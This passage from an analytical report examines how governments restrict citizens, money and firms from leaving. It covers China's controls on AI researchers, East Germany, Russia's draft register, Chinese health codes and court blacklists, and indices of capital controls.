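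The authority that imposes a ban must give the person its reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. That exception could be very wide because the third ground for a ban is also about security. Officials could therefore withhold this information in many of the cases where an engineer would most want to contest the decision.

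The government presents the regulation as harmless to most people. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it without mentioning AI researchers. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, confirms that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving.

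All of this can be true while AI specialists lose much of their freedom to travel. The regulation bans people who have broken a rule, but the approval system that Bloomberg described applies to people who have broken none. That system was in place four months before the regulation took effect. A de jure measure would date the change to September, as a penalty for offenders, while a de facto measure would date it to May or earlier, as a restriction on people with valuable skills.

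### Why a national score can miss such a ban

Suppose China's controls cover 500 people. That is one in 2.8 million of its population of 1.4 billion, too few to noticeably change a national average. But if those 500 are among only 1,000 people in the country who can lead the development of an advanced AI model, half of that group has lost the freedom to leave.

The scales are also too coarse to register some new restrictions. China already restricts particular groups, and Slipowitz and colleagues describe a wide range of controls on its ethnic minorities. An expert who knew this would probably have given China one of V-Dem's lower answers before 2026, and that answer still fits when officials extend the restrictions to one more small group. CIRI's scale is even coarser, with only three categories, and a country with a 1 would have to restrict travel severely before its score fell.

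A score that counts every citizen equally also measures leverage poorly. A government has the most reason to hold back the people with the highest *L*, those it gains most by keeping. An engineer whom a rival country would gladly hire has an unusually good outside option and is unusually valuable to her government, so her threat to leave is among the strongest any citizen has. A government can remove much of the leverage that exit gives its citizens by stopping a few hundred people like her, even if it lets everyone else travel.

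Better measures would therefore report the share of each group that is banned from leaving. For AI researchers, conference attendance might be a rough proxy. Organisers know which authors had papers accepted and which of them came, so they could compare attendance by Chinese company researchers and Chinese university researchers at the same event. This would help distinguish exit bans from visa refusals by the host country, which may also keep researchers away but would affect both groups. Attendance data would still miss anyone who had decided not to submit a paper.

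Counts of migrants are less useful here. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The travel controls that China introduced in 2025 and 2026 cannot be the main cause of a decline that began years earlier, and better jobs in China or stricter American visa rules could produce the same figure. The new controls may even increase departures for a while. InternetUA relays Bloomberg's view that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving, before they become important enough to restrict. A rise in emigration by young researchers could then be a sign that leaving is becoming harder.

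### Why some autocracies let people go

Closing the border has drawbacks for a ruler. It keeps discontented people inside, cuts off the money that emigrants send home and requires guards and paperwork. In a doctoral thesis, *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes*, Sitaula (2025) examined why some autocracies accept these drawbacks and others do not. She used V-Dem's measure of emigration freedom for authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 and fixed-effects models, which essentially compare each country with itself at other times. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as a long coastline.

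Regimes that relied more on repression had tighter exit controls, while those that relied more on co-optation (buying support with jobs, money or a share of power) had looser ones. Regimes in which one leader held most of the power also tended to restrict exit, and Sitaula gives North Korea as an example. The results showed no clear pattern for regimes that worked hard to justify their rule, for instance through ideology, though she had expected them to restrict exit too.

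Sitaula took her measures of repression and co-optation from V-Dem too, so some of the correlation may arise because experts with a low opinion of a regime marked it down on several questions at once. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A repressive government has reason to stop people from leaving, but a government can also become more repressive once its citizens can no longer respond by leaving.

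Michael Miller and Margaret Peters dealt with a similar problem in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020). They wanted to know how emigration affects the survival of autocracies, but autocrats' own policies affect how many people leave. Miller and Peters therefore used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each autocracy, and where they would go, given only its geography and social and economic conditions. Autocracies whose expected emigrants would mostly go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Autocracies with a larger expected flow of economic migrants tended to last longer and allow freer exit.

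On Miller and Peters's evidence, some autocrats open the border because it helps them stay in power, so an open border is not always a sign of restraint. Cuba, which had eased political pressure through the Mariel boatlift in 1980, opened its border again in 1994. After a rare anti-government protest in Havana on 5 August, Fidel Castro announced that the coastguard would no longer stop people from leaving by sea. More than 30,000 left on rafts and small boats within weeks, until an agreement with the United States ended the exodus. Cuba's score for freedom of movement might deserve to rise for those weeks, but the government had opened the border to weaken protest.

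Emigration can increase protest at home rather than relieve it. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied Sweden, which lost about a quarter of its population to emigration, mostly to the United States, in the decades before the First World War. Places with angrier workers might have had both more emigrants and more protest, so they compared the effects of severe frosts in the 1860s, which ruined harvests and drove people out, in places near an emigration port and places far from one. Where the frosts and a nearby port had led more people to emigrate, more of those who remained later joined the labour movement, took part in the general strike of 1909 and voted for the left.

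That contradicts the Italian study that Hirschman cited, in which the socialist vote was weaker where emigration was higher. The Swedish design is more convincing, because it uses differences in emigration that local politics did not cause. The Swedish finding also fits the game better. A Swedish farm worker with relatives in Minnesota could credibly threaten to leave, and employers and local elites had reason to listen to him because Swedish landowners, unlike Cuba's rulers, needed the people who were leaving.

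### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany comes close to an experiment in closing an exit. Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people left for West Germany, and the population fell to around 17 million. The government had sealed the border with West Germany in 1952, and from 1957 anyone who left without permission risked up to three years in prison. But people could still travel to East Berlin and take a local train into the western sectors. A measure based on rules would have classed the country as closed while roughly 200,000 people a year were leaving.

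The government closed this gap on 13 August 1961, when it began to build the Berlin Wall. West German records give these approximate numbers of arrivals from the East:

| Year | Arrivals | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 199,000 | Open in practice through Berlin |
| 1962 | 21,000 | Closed by the Wall |
| 1988 | 40,000 | Mostly by official permission |
| 1989 | 344,000 | Through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, then through the open Wall |

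Life in East Germany and the attractions of the West changed little between 1960 and 1962, while *C* rose enormously. The fall in arrivals therefore roughly estimates how many people the Wall held back, about 178,000 a year or 1% of the population. The year 1960 is a better baseline than the summer of 1961, when many people hurried to leave because they expected the border to close. The estimate counts only people who would have left in a given year, so the trapped share of the population must have been higher and would have grown each year the border stayed shut.

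As the idea of a margin would predict, the Wall also let the government ask more of those who remained, because few of them could respond by leaving. In the autumn of 1961, East Germany's leaders began a campaign for workers to produce more for the same pay. The country had no conscription while the border was open, largely because the leaders feared young men would go west to avoid it. They introduced it in January 1962, five months after the Wall went up.

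East Germany let some people leave. From 1964 it allowed pensioners to visit relatives in the West, and if they did not come back, the state no longer had to pay their pensions. It also expelled prominent critics and released political prisoners to West Germany in return for payment. These choices follow the logic of *L*, since the government kept workers in and let out people who cost it money or caused it trouble.

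Hirschman returned to the subject in a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. His 1970 book had treated exit and voice mostly as alternatives, and he thought this described East Germany well for most of its history. West Germany gave every East German citizenship on arrival, and the steady loss of dissatisfied and outspoken people left the opposition weaker than in Poland or Hungary, whose dissidents had no such second homeland to go to.

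The relationship changed in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans on 11 September and thousands more took refuge in West German embassies, above all in Prague. On Hirschman's account, people had usually planned their departure quietly and alone, but now they were leaving publicly and in large numbers, which shocked citizens who had no wish to go. Some of the first demonstrators in Leipzig shouted that they wanted to leave. Others soon answered that they were staying, which in that setting was a demand for change. The crowds there grew from several thousand on 25 September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Wall opened a month later.

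The loss of an exit route may also explain the growth of the Leipzig protests. On 3 October the government stopped visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, closing the easiest remaining route out. The largest increase in the crowds came after that, when people who might have left could only stay and protest. This would fit the argument in *Taking Voice Seriously* that a lack of exit can strengthen voice. But the demonstrations were already growing in late September, while the route was open, so Hirschman's mechanism probably started the movement and the closure added to it.

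In *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the relationship between emigration and protest across East German counties. Protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell as emigration increased further. They attribute the rise to the signal that departures sent to those who stayed, and the fall to the loss of friends and colleagues with whom people would have protested. The same number of departures could therefore have opposite effects on opposition in different towns.

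## Travel and payment controls run by software

The Berlin Wall stopped almost everyone, including people whom East Germany had little reason to keep. A government with linked databases can stop specific people at the airport or when they buy a ticket, while everyone else travels as before under the same general law.

### From a name to a refusal

Russia's electronic draft register shows how such a control works. Suppose that Viktor, a 22-year-old in Ryazan, is liable for military service.

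1. The state identifies him by linking its records. EUAA's *Electronic military register*, from the European Union's asylum agency, lists what the register is designed to hold, including addresses, jobs, health, tax and court history.
2. The enlistment office classifies him as someone to summon and posts a notice in the register.
3. The software flags him. According to Meduza's *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026), the travel ban starts the moment the notice enters the register. The notice counts as delivered seven days later, whether or not he has seen it.
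4. A border guard checks his passport, sees the ban and turns him back. If he ignores the summons for more than 20 days, he also loses the right to drive, borrow or sell property. That last ban could leave him without the money to emigrate even if he found a way across the border.
5. He can appeal, or he can lift the ban by reporting to the enlistment office, which may send him to the army.

To flag Viktor and refuse him at the border, a system only has to check his passport against a list, which an ordinary database can do without AI. AI could help identify him by matching his face to a camera image, or help classify people by predicting who is likely to flee.

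### Russia's draft register in practice

In 2022, Russians who wanted to avoid mobilisation could leave the country or ignore the summons and risk a fine of 3,000 rubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026). The register makes both harder. In practice, its travel ban applies even to men who intend to report. A notice asking a man to update his personal details is enough to trigger it, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026). ThePrint's summary of the new law described the ban more narrowly, as a penalty for men who fail to report.

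It took years for the law to have much effect at the border:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Vladimir Putin signs the law |
| September 2024 | The register of draft notices starts in test mode |
| May 2025 | The register becomes fully operational |
| September 2025 | Border officers tell a man they turn back that his is the first such case they have met |
| March 2026 | Lawyers see a clear rise in refusals at airports |
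| April 2026 | Belarus stops a Russian conscript at Minsk airport |
| September 2026 | A rights group reports the first refusal of a reservist |

Russian conscripts banned from leaving the country could still get out through Belarus, much as East Germans could through Berlin before the Wall. That route began to close when Belarusian border officers gained access to a "common database" of Russian travel restrictions, which a Belarusian official described in The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). A measure based on rules would date the loss of exit to April 2023, while one based on refusals would date it to late 2025 or 2026.

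The best figures on enforcement come from Get Lost, a group that helps men avoid Russian military service. The Moscow Times' Russian service, in *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026), reports that 73 conscripts who contacted the group tried to leave between 18 and 31 August 2026, of whom 50 got out and 23 did not. This 32% refusal rate can't be generalized to all conscripts, because men who expect trouble are more likely to contact such a group, and some of the 73 had no ban against them.

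The individual cases also show errors in both directions. One man found no ban in the register before his flight to Yerevan, but border officers refused him, and the ban appeared in his account minutes later. Another crossed into Kazakhstan although the register showed a ban. The Moscow Times' Russian service reports in *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) that the reservist stopped in September had answered his summons in November 2025, but the register listed him as absent. Get Lost cautions that his case does not prove a general ban on reservists.

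Russia may next restrict travel at the passport application stage. In October 2026 the state news agency TASS reported that officials could reject an application from a man of draft age who has no military ID. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this is a new rule. If officials apply it, some men would never reach the border, so fewer would be refused there.

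### Health codes and court lists in China

In June 2022, customers of several small banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, because the banks had blocked withdrawals. At the time, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to enter many public places. A red code was meant for people infected with COVID-19 and their close contacts. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that some depositors' green codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station.

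Investigators found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them when they scanned a code at a particular site. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, two city officials made the decision and three others carried it out. All five were punished. Changing the depositors' records was enough to make the app enforce the decision automatically wherever someone had to show a code, and this required no AI. The codes restricted movement within China, but they affected both exit and voice, because the depositors wanted to withdraw their money from the banks or, failing that, to protest.

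Getting a code corrected was unpredictable. Global Times reported that the city hotline first told callers the city could not help, and that local staff blamed database errors. The investigation later showed that the red codes were deliberate. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that when some depositors' codes turned red again in July, many turned green immediately after a call to the hotline.

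China's courts run a much larger system, a list of people who fail to obey a judgment, typically by not paying a debt. Airlines and railways automatically check buyers' identity documents against it. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). Because courts compile the list, this part of China's social credit system doesn't fit foreign commentators' frequent description of the system as an AI that scores citizens.

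The ban covers flights and high-speed trains. A debtor can still take a slow train to a land border, so the ban makes leaving harder but does not necessarily prevent it. In 2024 the courts added 2.457 million entries to the list and removed 2.821 million, which made the list shrink for the first time since the system began, according to 智通財經 (2025). *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that the list shrank again in 2025 and cites an official who credits better compliance. But the top court has told judges to separate debtors who refuse to pay from those who cannot (GMT8 Press, *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*), so part of the decline may come from more careful listing.

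### Absher and guardians' permission

Absher is a Saudi government app for routine tasks such as renewing documents and paying fines. Until 2019, Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. A guardian could use Absher to grant or cancel that permission for one or more trips, and to get a text message when a woman in his charge used her passport. The software did not need AI to record his choice and send it to the border.

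Absher made an existing rule easier to enforce, but it also made permission easier to give and to fake. In 2019 two sisters, Maha and Wafa al-Subaie, used their father's phone to approve their own departure and fled to Georgia. That August the government allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without a guardian's consent. Absher remained in use, so the gain in freedom came from a change in the law rather than in technology.

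### Does AI make selective control cheaper?

A government that could block exit only for the people it most wants to keep would avoid most of the drawbacks of a closed border. The argument that AI makes this practical depends on AI lowering the cost of surveillance, correctly identifying whom to stop, and reducing the number of officials who must cooperate.

AI saves little work at an airport, because officers already check every passport and checking it against a list takes almost no extra work. It helps more in finding people elsewhere. In 2023 Moscow's chief enlistment officer confirmed that the city used its facial recognition cameras to find where conscripts lived, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). Many men did not live at their registered addresses, so officials could not hand them a summons. Human Rights Watch's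 *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports of at least seven men whom police had detained within a month after the system flagged them. An AFP report in Kyiv Post describes a conscript who avoided the metro for weeks. Police caught him the first time he used it again, and he was in a military unit within three days.

These cases show that the cameras can find people, but not how many they miss or what each arrest costs. Moscow also has far more cameras than most places. Facial recognition affects exit mainly indirectly, by making it harder for a man who cannot leave the country to hide within it.

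The assumption about accuracy is weaker. In the Chinese, Russian and Saudi cases, the authorities or guardians could select people by a known fact, such as a debt, bank account, age or family relationship. AI would add more where no such fact is available, for instance in predicting which engineers are about to emigrate. But it is hard to find rare targets without also flagging many other people. Suppose that 10 million people travel each year and the government wants to stop 1,000 of them. A model that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would stop 900 targets and about 100,000 other people.

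A second check could reduce those errors at a modest cost. If officers spent half an hour on each flagged person, about 30 full-time staff could review them all. But the check works only if officers can tell a future emigrant from a tourist, and both may have a return ticket. A government that skipped the check would stop about 100 harmless travellers for every target, bringing back some of the drawbacks of a closed border.

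Russian banks offer an example of the problem, although their purpose was to stop fraud. In January 2026 the central bank raised the number of warning signs for suspicious payments from 6 to 12. Within weeks, banks temporarily blocked 2–3 million accounts and cards, compared with about 330,000 in an average month of 2025, according to www1.ru (2026). Some of the people affected were making ordinary purchases. Better models might make fewer mistakes, but a government willing to tolerate complaints can also block people on a large scale with crude rules.

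The evidence is mixed on how much cooperation these controls need from officials. Adding a new name now takes very little. In Zhengzhou, five officials were enough to restrict 1,317 people. Turning someone back at the border also requires little of the officer. Officers who did so to a man in September 2025 told him that the ban was in their database and they could do nothing about it, according to IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet. But many agencies had to connect their systems first, and that took years of official cooperation. At the end of 2025 a man under Russian restrictions could still take out loans because nobody had written the rules for activating those bans, a lawyer explained in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). By March 2026 lawyers were hearing from people who could not get a driving licence or complete a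 property sale.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the argument. Linked databases have made selective control easy, and AI has helped the police find people the databases had already flagged. None of these cases shows an AI system deciding who may leave.

These tools also make legal travel faster for most travellers, as their defenders point out. Passport gates that recognise faces shorten queues, and a guardian can approve a trip by phone instead of visiting an office. But these benefits can hide the harm to other travellers. Suppose software lowers the exit cost *C* by 1 for 99.9% of people and raises it by 50 for the other 0.1%. The average exit cost falls by about 0.95, although one person in a thousand may now be unable to leave. Faster travel for everyone else also makes selective control more attractive to a government, because it can keep the benefits of an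 open border.

### What to count

Since averages hide selective bans, a useful measure would start with the number of people on exit lists per 100,000. The available counts are hard to compare:

| List | Count | Per 100,000 people | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian debtors, January 2026 | 8.9 million orders | About 6,100 orders | Bailiffs |
| Chinese defaulters, listed by July 2019 | 14.5 million people | About 1,000 people | Courts |
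| Henan depositors, June 2022 | 1,317 people | About 1 in the province | Two city officials |
| Russian conscripts | No known official count | Unknown | Enlistment offices |

The Russian debt figure counts orders, and one debtor can have several. *Travel bans for Russian debtors increase by 40%* (Кодряну) reports that bailiffs issued 9.2 million orders in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. But the number in force rose from 6.3 million to 8.9 million, partly because orders that used to expire after six months have been indefinite since October 2023. The measure should therefore count bans in force as well as new ones, since a count of new orders alone would have suggested that leaving had become easier.

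A ban on parents who owe child support may be easier to defend than a much smaller ban on protesters, so the size of a list is not enough to show how repressive it is. It helps to know what share of the people on it were blocked without a court order. That share was 100% in Zhengzhou, and it is close to zero for China's defaulters, because courts compile that list. In Russia, enlistment offices impose the draft bans without going to a judge. These figures are inferred from the procedures, as none of the governments appears to publish the share. A low share would be reassuring only where courts are independent.

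The time an appeal takes should be measured until the person can actually cross the border. One conscript from Novosibirsk persuaded his enlistment office to cancel a ban, but border officers refused him again two days later because their system still showed it. The share of appellants cleared within 30 days would be more informative than the average time for a successful appeal. If three of ten people succeed after five days and the other seven never do, that average is five days, even though only 30% of the appellants can leave. No official figures for either measure seem to exist in these cases.

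Some people never appeal because appealing is dangerous. Moscow enlistment offices flag men who challenge their conscription in court as if they were draft dodgers, according to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). Cameras can then lead the police to them. Others cannot find out whether they are on a list. Foreigners, for example, cannot check China's court lists because the public search page accepts only Chinese names and ID numbers, as China Justice Observer explains.

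Successful appeals therefore understate the error rate, which is the share of people on a list who do not meet the legal conditions for being there. An independent auditor could estimate this rate by checking a random sample of entries against the original records. On a list as long as Russia's debt register, even a 1% error rate would mean 89,000 wrongful orders. The auditor would also have to check entries against the list's purpose, because the red codes in Zhengzhou were all wrong even though they matched what officials had ordered. None of the governments in these cases is known to publish such an audit.

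## Measuring whether money and firms can leave

Capital controls are rules that limit moving money or assets across a border. They can raise the exit cost *C* even for people who face no exit ban, because a family that has to leave its savings behind is only partly free to go. They also affect people who stay, because moving savings abroad is a form of partial exit.

### Kinds of capital control

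Governments mainly use five kinds of control on money going out:

| Control | Example | Effect on someone who is leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Residents may not buy foreign shares | Closes that route completely |
| Ceiling | China lets each citizen buy $50,000 of foreign currency a year | At that pace, $500,000 takes ten years to move |
| Approval | The central bank must agree to each large transfer | Adds delay and the risk of refusal |
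| Tax | In 1999 Malaysia taxed some foreign investors up to 30% of what they took out | Lets the money go at a known cost |
| Forced conversion | Exporters must sell their dollars at the official rate | Leaves less foreign currency in private hands |

Limits on outflows usually matter more for exit than limits on inflows, because they apply to wealth already inside the country. A limit on inflows, such as a tax on short-term foreign loans, mostly affects outsiders bringing money in. An index that averages the two could give the same score to a country that traps its residents' savings and one that discourages foreign speculators. But a ban on selling a company to foreigners counts as a limit on inflows, because the buyer's money would come in, yet it stops its owners from getting out.

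### Turning the rules into an index

Nearly all indices of capital controls draw on one report on exchange restrictions, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has issued every year since 1950. It describes each member country's rules.

The best-known index, by the economists Menzie Chinn and Hiro Ito, starts from four yes-or-no questions: whether the government keeps more than one exchange rate, restricts payments for trade and services, restricts capital transactions such as buying shares or lending abroad, and makes exporters surrender their foreign earnings. Chinn and Ito combine the answers into their first principal component, a weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation the four have in common.

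Chinn and Ito average the latest five years of answers on capital transactions. If a fully open country restricted these transactions, this part of the index would fall by only a fifth in the first year and take five years to reach the bottom. The index is useful for comparing decades, but it would be very slow to show that savers were losing the ability to move money abroad. It also doesn't separate outflows from inflows.

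Andrés Fernández and his co-authors published a finer dataset in 2016. It divides capital transactions into 32 categories, covering shares and bonds, investment funds, derivatives, credit, direct investment and real estate. Each category gets 1 if the government restricts it and 0 if not, and the averages give separate scores for inflows and outflows. A researcher can see, for example, that a country lets its residents buy foreign shares but not foreign houses. However, the score would not change if a government cut the yearly allowance for foreign shares from $50,000 to $500, because that category was already scored 1.

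*Motivating Capital Controls* (Baba, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) offers two indices of capital controls for 190 countries. The first is the share of 56 categories that a country restricts. Of these, 26 concern outflows, including whether residents may hold bank accounts abroad. Earlier indices generally ignored that restriction, although an emigrant may need a foreign account before leaving. The second index tracks each tightening or easing of controls, so it would register a cut in an allowance.

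The longest record is in *Expanding the Landscape of Cross-Border Flow Restrictions* (Bergant, Fernández and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to label 41,030 policy changes in 195 countries, most with an exact date. Research assistants and co-authors labelled a few thousand changes by hand, and the model learned from these to classify whether a change tightened or loosened the rules and whether it affected inflows or outflows. Only a fifth of the changes concerned capital transactions. The rest covered areas such as banks, foreign exchange markets and payments for imports, where rules can also affect how easily money leaves.

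These records are the basis for two indices, both called iBoP, for integrated balance of payments. The first, iBoP-C, adds up changes in the rules, so a country that tightens three rules and loosens one adds 2 to its score. Every country starts at zero, so the index shows whether a country has become more or less strict but not which of two countries is stricter. The second, iBoP-S, measures the level of restriction by averaging yes-or-no answers across more than 200 kinds of rule.

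| Index | Years | Frequency | Separates outflows | Registers a tighter limit on something already restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinn-Ito | From 1970 | Yearly | No | No |
| Fernández | 1995–2019 | Yearly | Yes | No |
| Baba, level | 1999–2022 | Monthly | Yes | No |
| Baba, changes | 1999–2022 | Monthly | Yes | Yes |
| iBoP-C | 1950–2022 | Daily | Yes | Yes |
| iBoP-S | From 1995 | Yearly | For capital transactions | No |

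In tests, the model correctly classified changes as tightening or loosening 87% of the time, compared with about 91% for human annotators. It identified the direction of the flow, which matters most for exit, only 81% of the time. Errors of this size may largely cancel out in an average over thousands of changes, but anyone studying a single country should read the original entries. The model outperformed two general-purpose models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B, but both are small and now old, so a current one might do better.

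### Weighing a ban against a form

Counting every change equally can give the wrong sign. Suppose a government bans its residents from buying foreign shares and then abolishes five reporting forms. This counts as one tightening and five loosenings, so iBoP-C falls by 4 and the country appears to have opened up.

Bergant and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted version of the index: 1 for a ban, 0.75 for an approval requirement, 0.5 for a ceiling, 0.25 for a tax and 0.1 for a notification or document. The ban now adds 1 and the five forms subtract 0.5, so the index rises by 0.5.

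By the end of the period, the average country had loosened by about 40 measures on balance with equal weights, and by about 10 with the new weights. Part of that difference arises simply because most of the new weights are well below 1. The change in timing is more informative. Outflow restrictions start easing in the 1970s in the unweighted index but in the 1990s in the weighted one, so much of the early loosening probably concerned minor rules. The weights are still crude, since a tax gets 0.25 whether the rate is 1% or 50%.

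Bergant and colleagues tested their method by using the model to recreate the Fernández dataset, and the results matched closely. The average iBoP-C score also had a correlation of 0.94 with the average Chinn-Ito score over time. This is good evidence that the model reads the IMF's reports correctly, but weaker evidence about how freely money moves, because all these indices rely on the same reports. Most countries have also become more open since the 1980s, so the averages would rise together even if the indices disagreed about many individual countries.

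The same comparison included a measure by Ethan Ilzetzki and co-authors of how many countries have dual, multiple or parallel exchange rates. Its correlation with an extended version of the Fernández data was −0.12. This is a reason to look at prices as well as rules, but it does not prove that the rules are irrelevant, because the two series overlap only from 1995, a short period for comparing averages.

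### The price of getting money out

When a government rations foreign currency, people who want more than their share buy it on the street. If the official rate is 10 pesos per dollar and the street rate is 14, the street premium is 40%. A family with 140,000 pesos would have $14,000 at the official rate but gets only $10,000 on the street, a loss of about 29%. In general, a premium of *p* means a loss of *p*/(1 + *p*), so a premium of 100% costs savers half the official value of their savings.

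This is a direct estimate of part of *C*, but it needs two adjustments. If the family may buy its first $2,000 at the official rate, it ends up with about $10,570 and loses 24%. The official rate may also be a poor benchmark, because the government can hold it at 10 only by refusing to sell dollars to most people who want them. If the peso would trade at 12 without controls, the family could have had at most about $11,670, and the controls cost it 14%.

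The premium can be misleading on its own, as it was in Argentina in December 2023. The government devalued the peso from about 366 to 800 per dollar while the street rate stayed near 1,000, so the premium fell from roughly 170% to 25% almost overnight. But a saver who had to buy dollars on the street still got about as many for her pesos as before.

A low premium is ambiguous, like a low number of emigrants. It may mean that the controls are weak or that few people currently want to move their money. Very harsh punishment could also stop the street trade, leaving no reliable price to measure. Even so, prices reflect restrictions that don't appear in the rules, such as when an official stops granting approvals without changing the law. Ilzetzki and his co-authors lose much of this detail by counting any premium of 10% or more as a yes, which puts 10% and 170% in the same category.

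### Controls that answer a crisis

Many governments restrict outflows to survive a financial crisis, not to trap people. Suppose 100 savers each have a claim to one dollar, but the central bank has only 60 dollars. If everyone tries to withdraw at once, the first 60 get their dollar and the other 40 get nothing, so each saver wants to withdraw first. But they may all be better off if the government stops withdrawals, because everyone may eventually get most of their money if the economy recovers.

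The data fit this explanation. Bergant and colleagues found that a country typically changes about one rule a year, and that a financial crisis adds 1.3 more. Changes to outflow rules increase more than twice as much as changes to inflow rules. The increase occurs mainly in currency and government debt crises, and banking crises alone have no clear effect. Changes to the rules on capital transactions do not increase significantly. Governments act more through foreign exchange markets and rules on import payments and export earnings, so an index limited to capital transactions could miss much of the tightening during a crisis.

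They also looked for the stated motives behind 153 controls that 41 countries had introduced since 2012. The most common was fear of disruptive outflows (37%), followed by concern about the exchange rate (31%) and excessive borrowing (22%). Long-term goals accounted for 20% and geopolitics for 13%, and some controls had several motives. These figures depend on officials being truthful, and a government that wanted to trap its citizens' savings would be unlikely to announce it. For 36 of the controls, the researchers could not identify a motive from official statements and used ChatGPT to identify one.

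Iceland is the strongest example of a government restricting capital to protect its currency rather than to trap people's money. Its three largest banks collapsed within about a week in October 2008. Foreign investors held krónur worth roughly 40% of a year's national output, and a rush to sell them could have destroyed the currency, which had already lost about half its value. In November the government, with the IMF's support, stopped most capital from leaving, and Icelanders had to show a ticket to buy foreign currency for a holiday.

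People could still leave Iceland, and in 2009 nearly 5,000 more left than arrived, about 1.5% of the population. Icelanders also kept a say in politics. Protests brought down the government in January 2009, and voters later rejected two deals to repay Britain and the Netherlands for savings lost in an Icelandic bank.

Getting money out took much longer. The controls were supposed to be temporary, but the government did not lift most of them until March 2017, and some foreign holders of krónur had to wait until 2019. In June 2016 the central bank offered to exchange these investors' krónur at 190 per euro, when the official rate was about 140. Those who accepted lost around 26% of the official value of their holdings, close to the loss in the peso example.

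Emergency controls can also become convenient for a government. For years, Icelandic pension funds had to invest nearly all their new savings at home, which gave the state and local companies a captive group of lenders. There was a good reason for the controls, but this side effect gave some borrowers an interest in keeping them.

The objection is right about motives but does not change the measurement. An Icelandic saver in 2010 could not freely move her money abroad, whatever the government intended. A good index would record that loss and judge the motive separately. To judge the motive, it helps to know whether people can still leave, whether critics face the same rules as everyone else, and whether the controls end when the crisis does. Iceland does well on the first two and less well on the third. Bergant and colleagues note that governments tend to lift outflow controls fairly quickly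 once conditions improve, but that poorer countries are less likely to loosen them.

### How a government can hold on to a firm

A firm can leave by moving its legal seat, its staff and technology, or its ownership. Governments can make each of these expensive or forbid it.

Exit taxes fall on gains that exist only on paper. Suppose a founder paid $1 million for shares that are now worth $11 million. Normally she would pay tax when she sold them, but an exit tax treats her as having sold them on the day she leaves. At 25%, she owes $2.5 million without having received any money. If she would otherwise have paid the same tax ten years later, her lasting loss is only the use of the money for those ten years, worth just under $1 million at 5% interest. But she needs $2.5 million now, and may have to sell part of her company to get it. Like the Bangladeshi families who could not afford to move,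 she faces an upfront cost much larger than her lasting loss. European Union law reduces this problem by letting companies that move within the EU pay over five years.

Governments defend these taxes by arguing that the gain arose while the owner benefited from the country's courts, roads and educated workers. That is a reasonable argument for taxing the gain, but less so for collecting the tax before the owner sells the asset.

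A government can also refuse to recognise a move. Since 2004, when an American company puts itself under a foreign parent, US tax law has generally continued to treat it as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent and it does little real business in the new country. Controls on technology can be stricter. They might let an AI company move its registered office but not its models or engineers, which are most of what it has.

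### Manus tries to leave China

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out complicated tasks with little supervision. Its founders started the company in Beijing and moved it to Singapore in July 2025. Singapore is a popular choice for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from their origins (Fortune, 2026). In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

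China's commerce ministry announced a review of the sale on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March regulators summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) adds that both men were based in Singapore. Both articles relay a Financial Times report that relied on anonymous sources, so they are not independent accounts.

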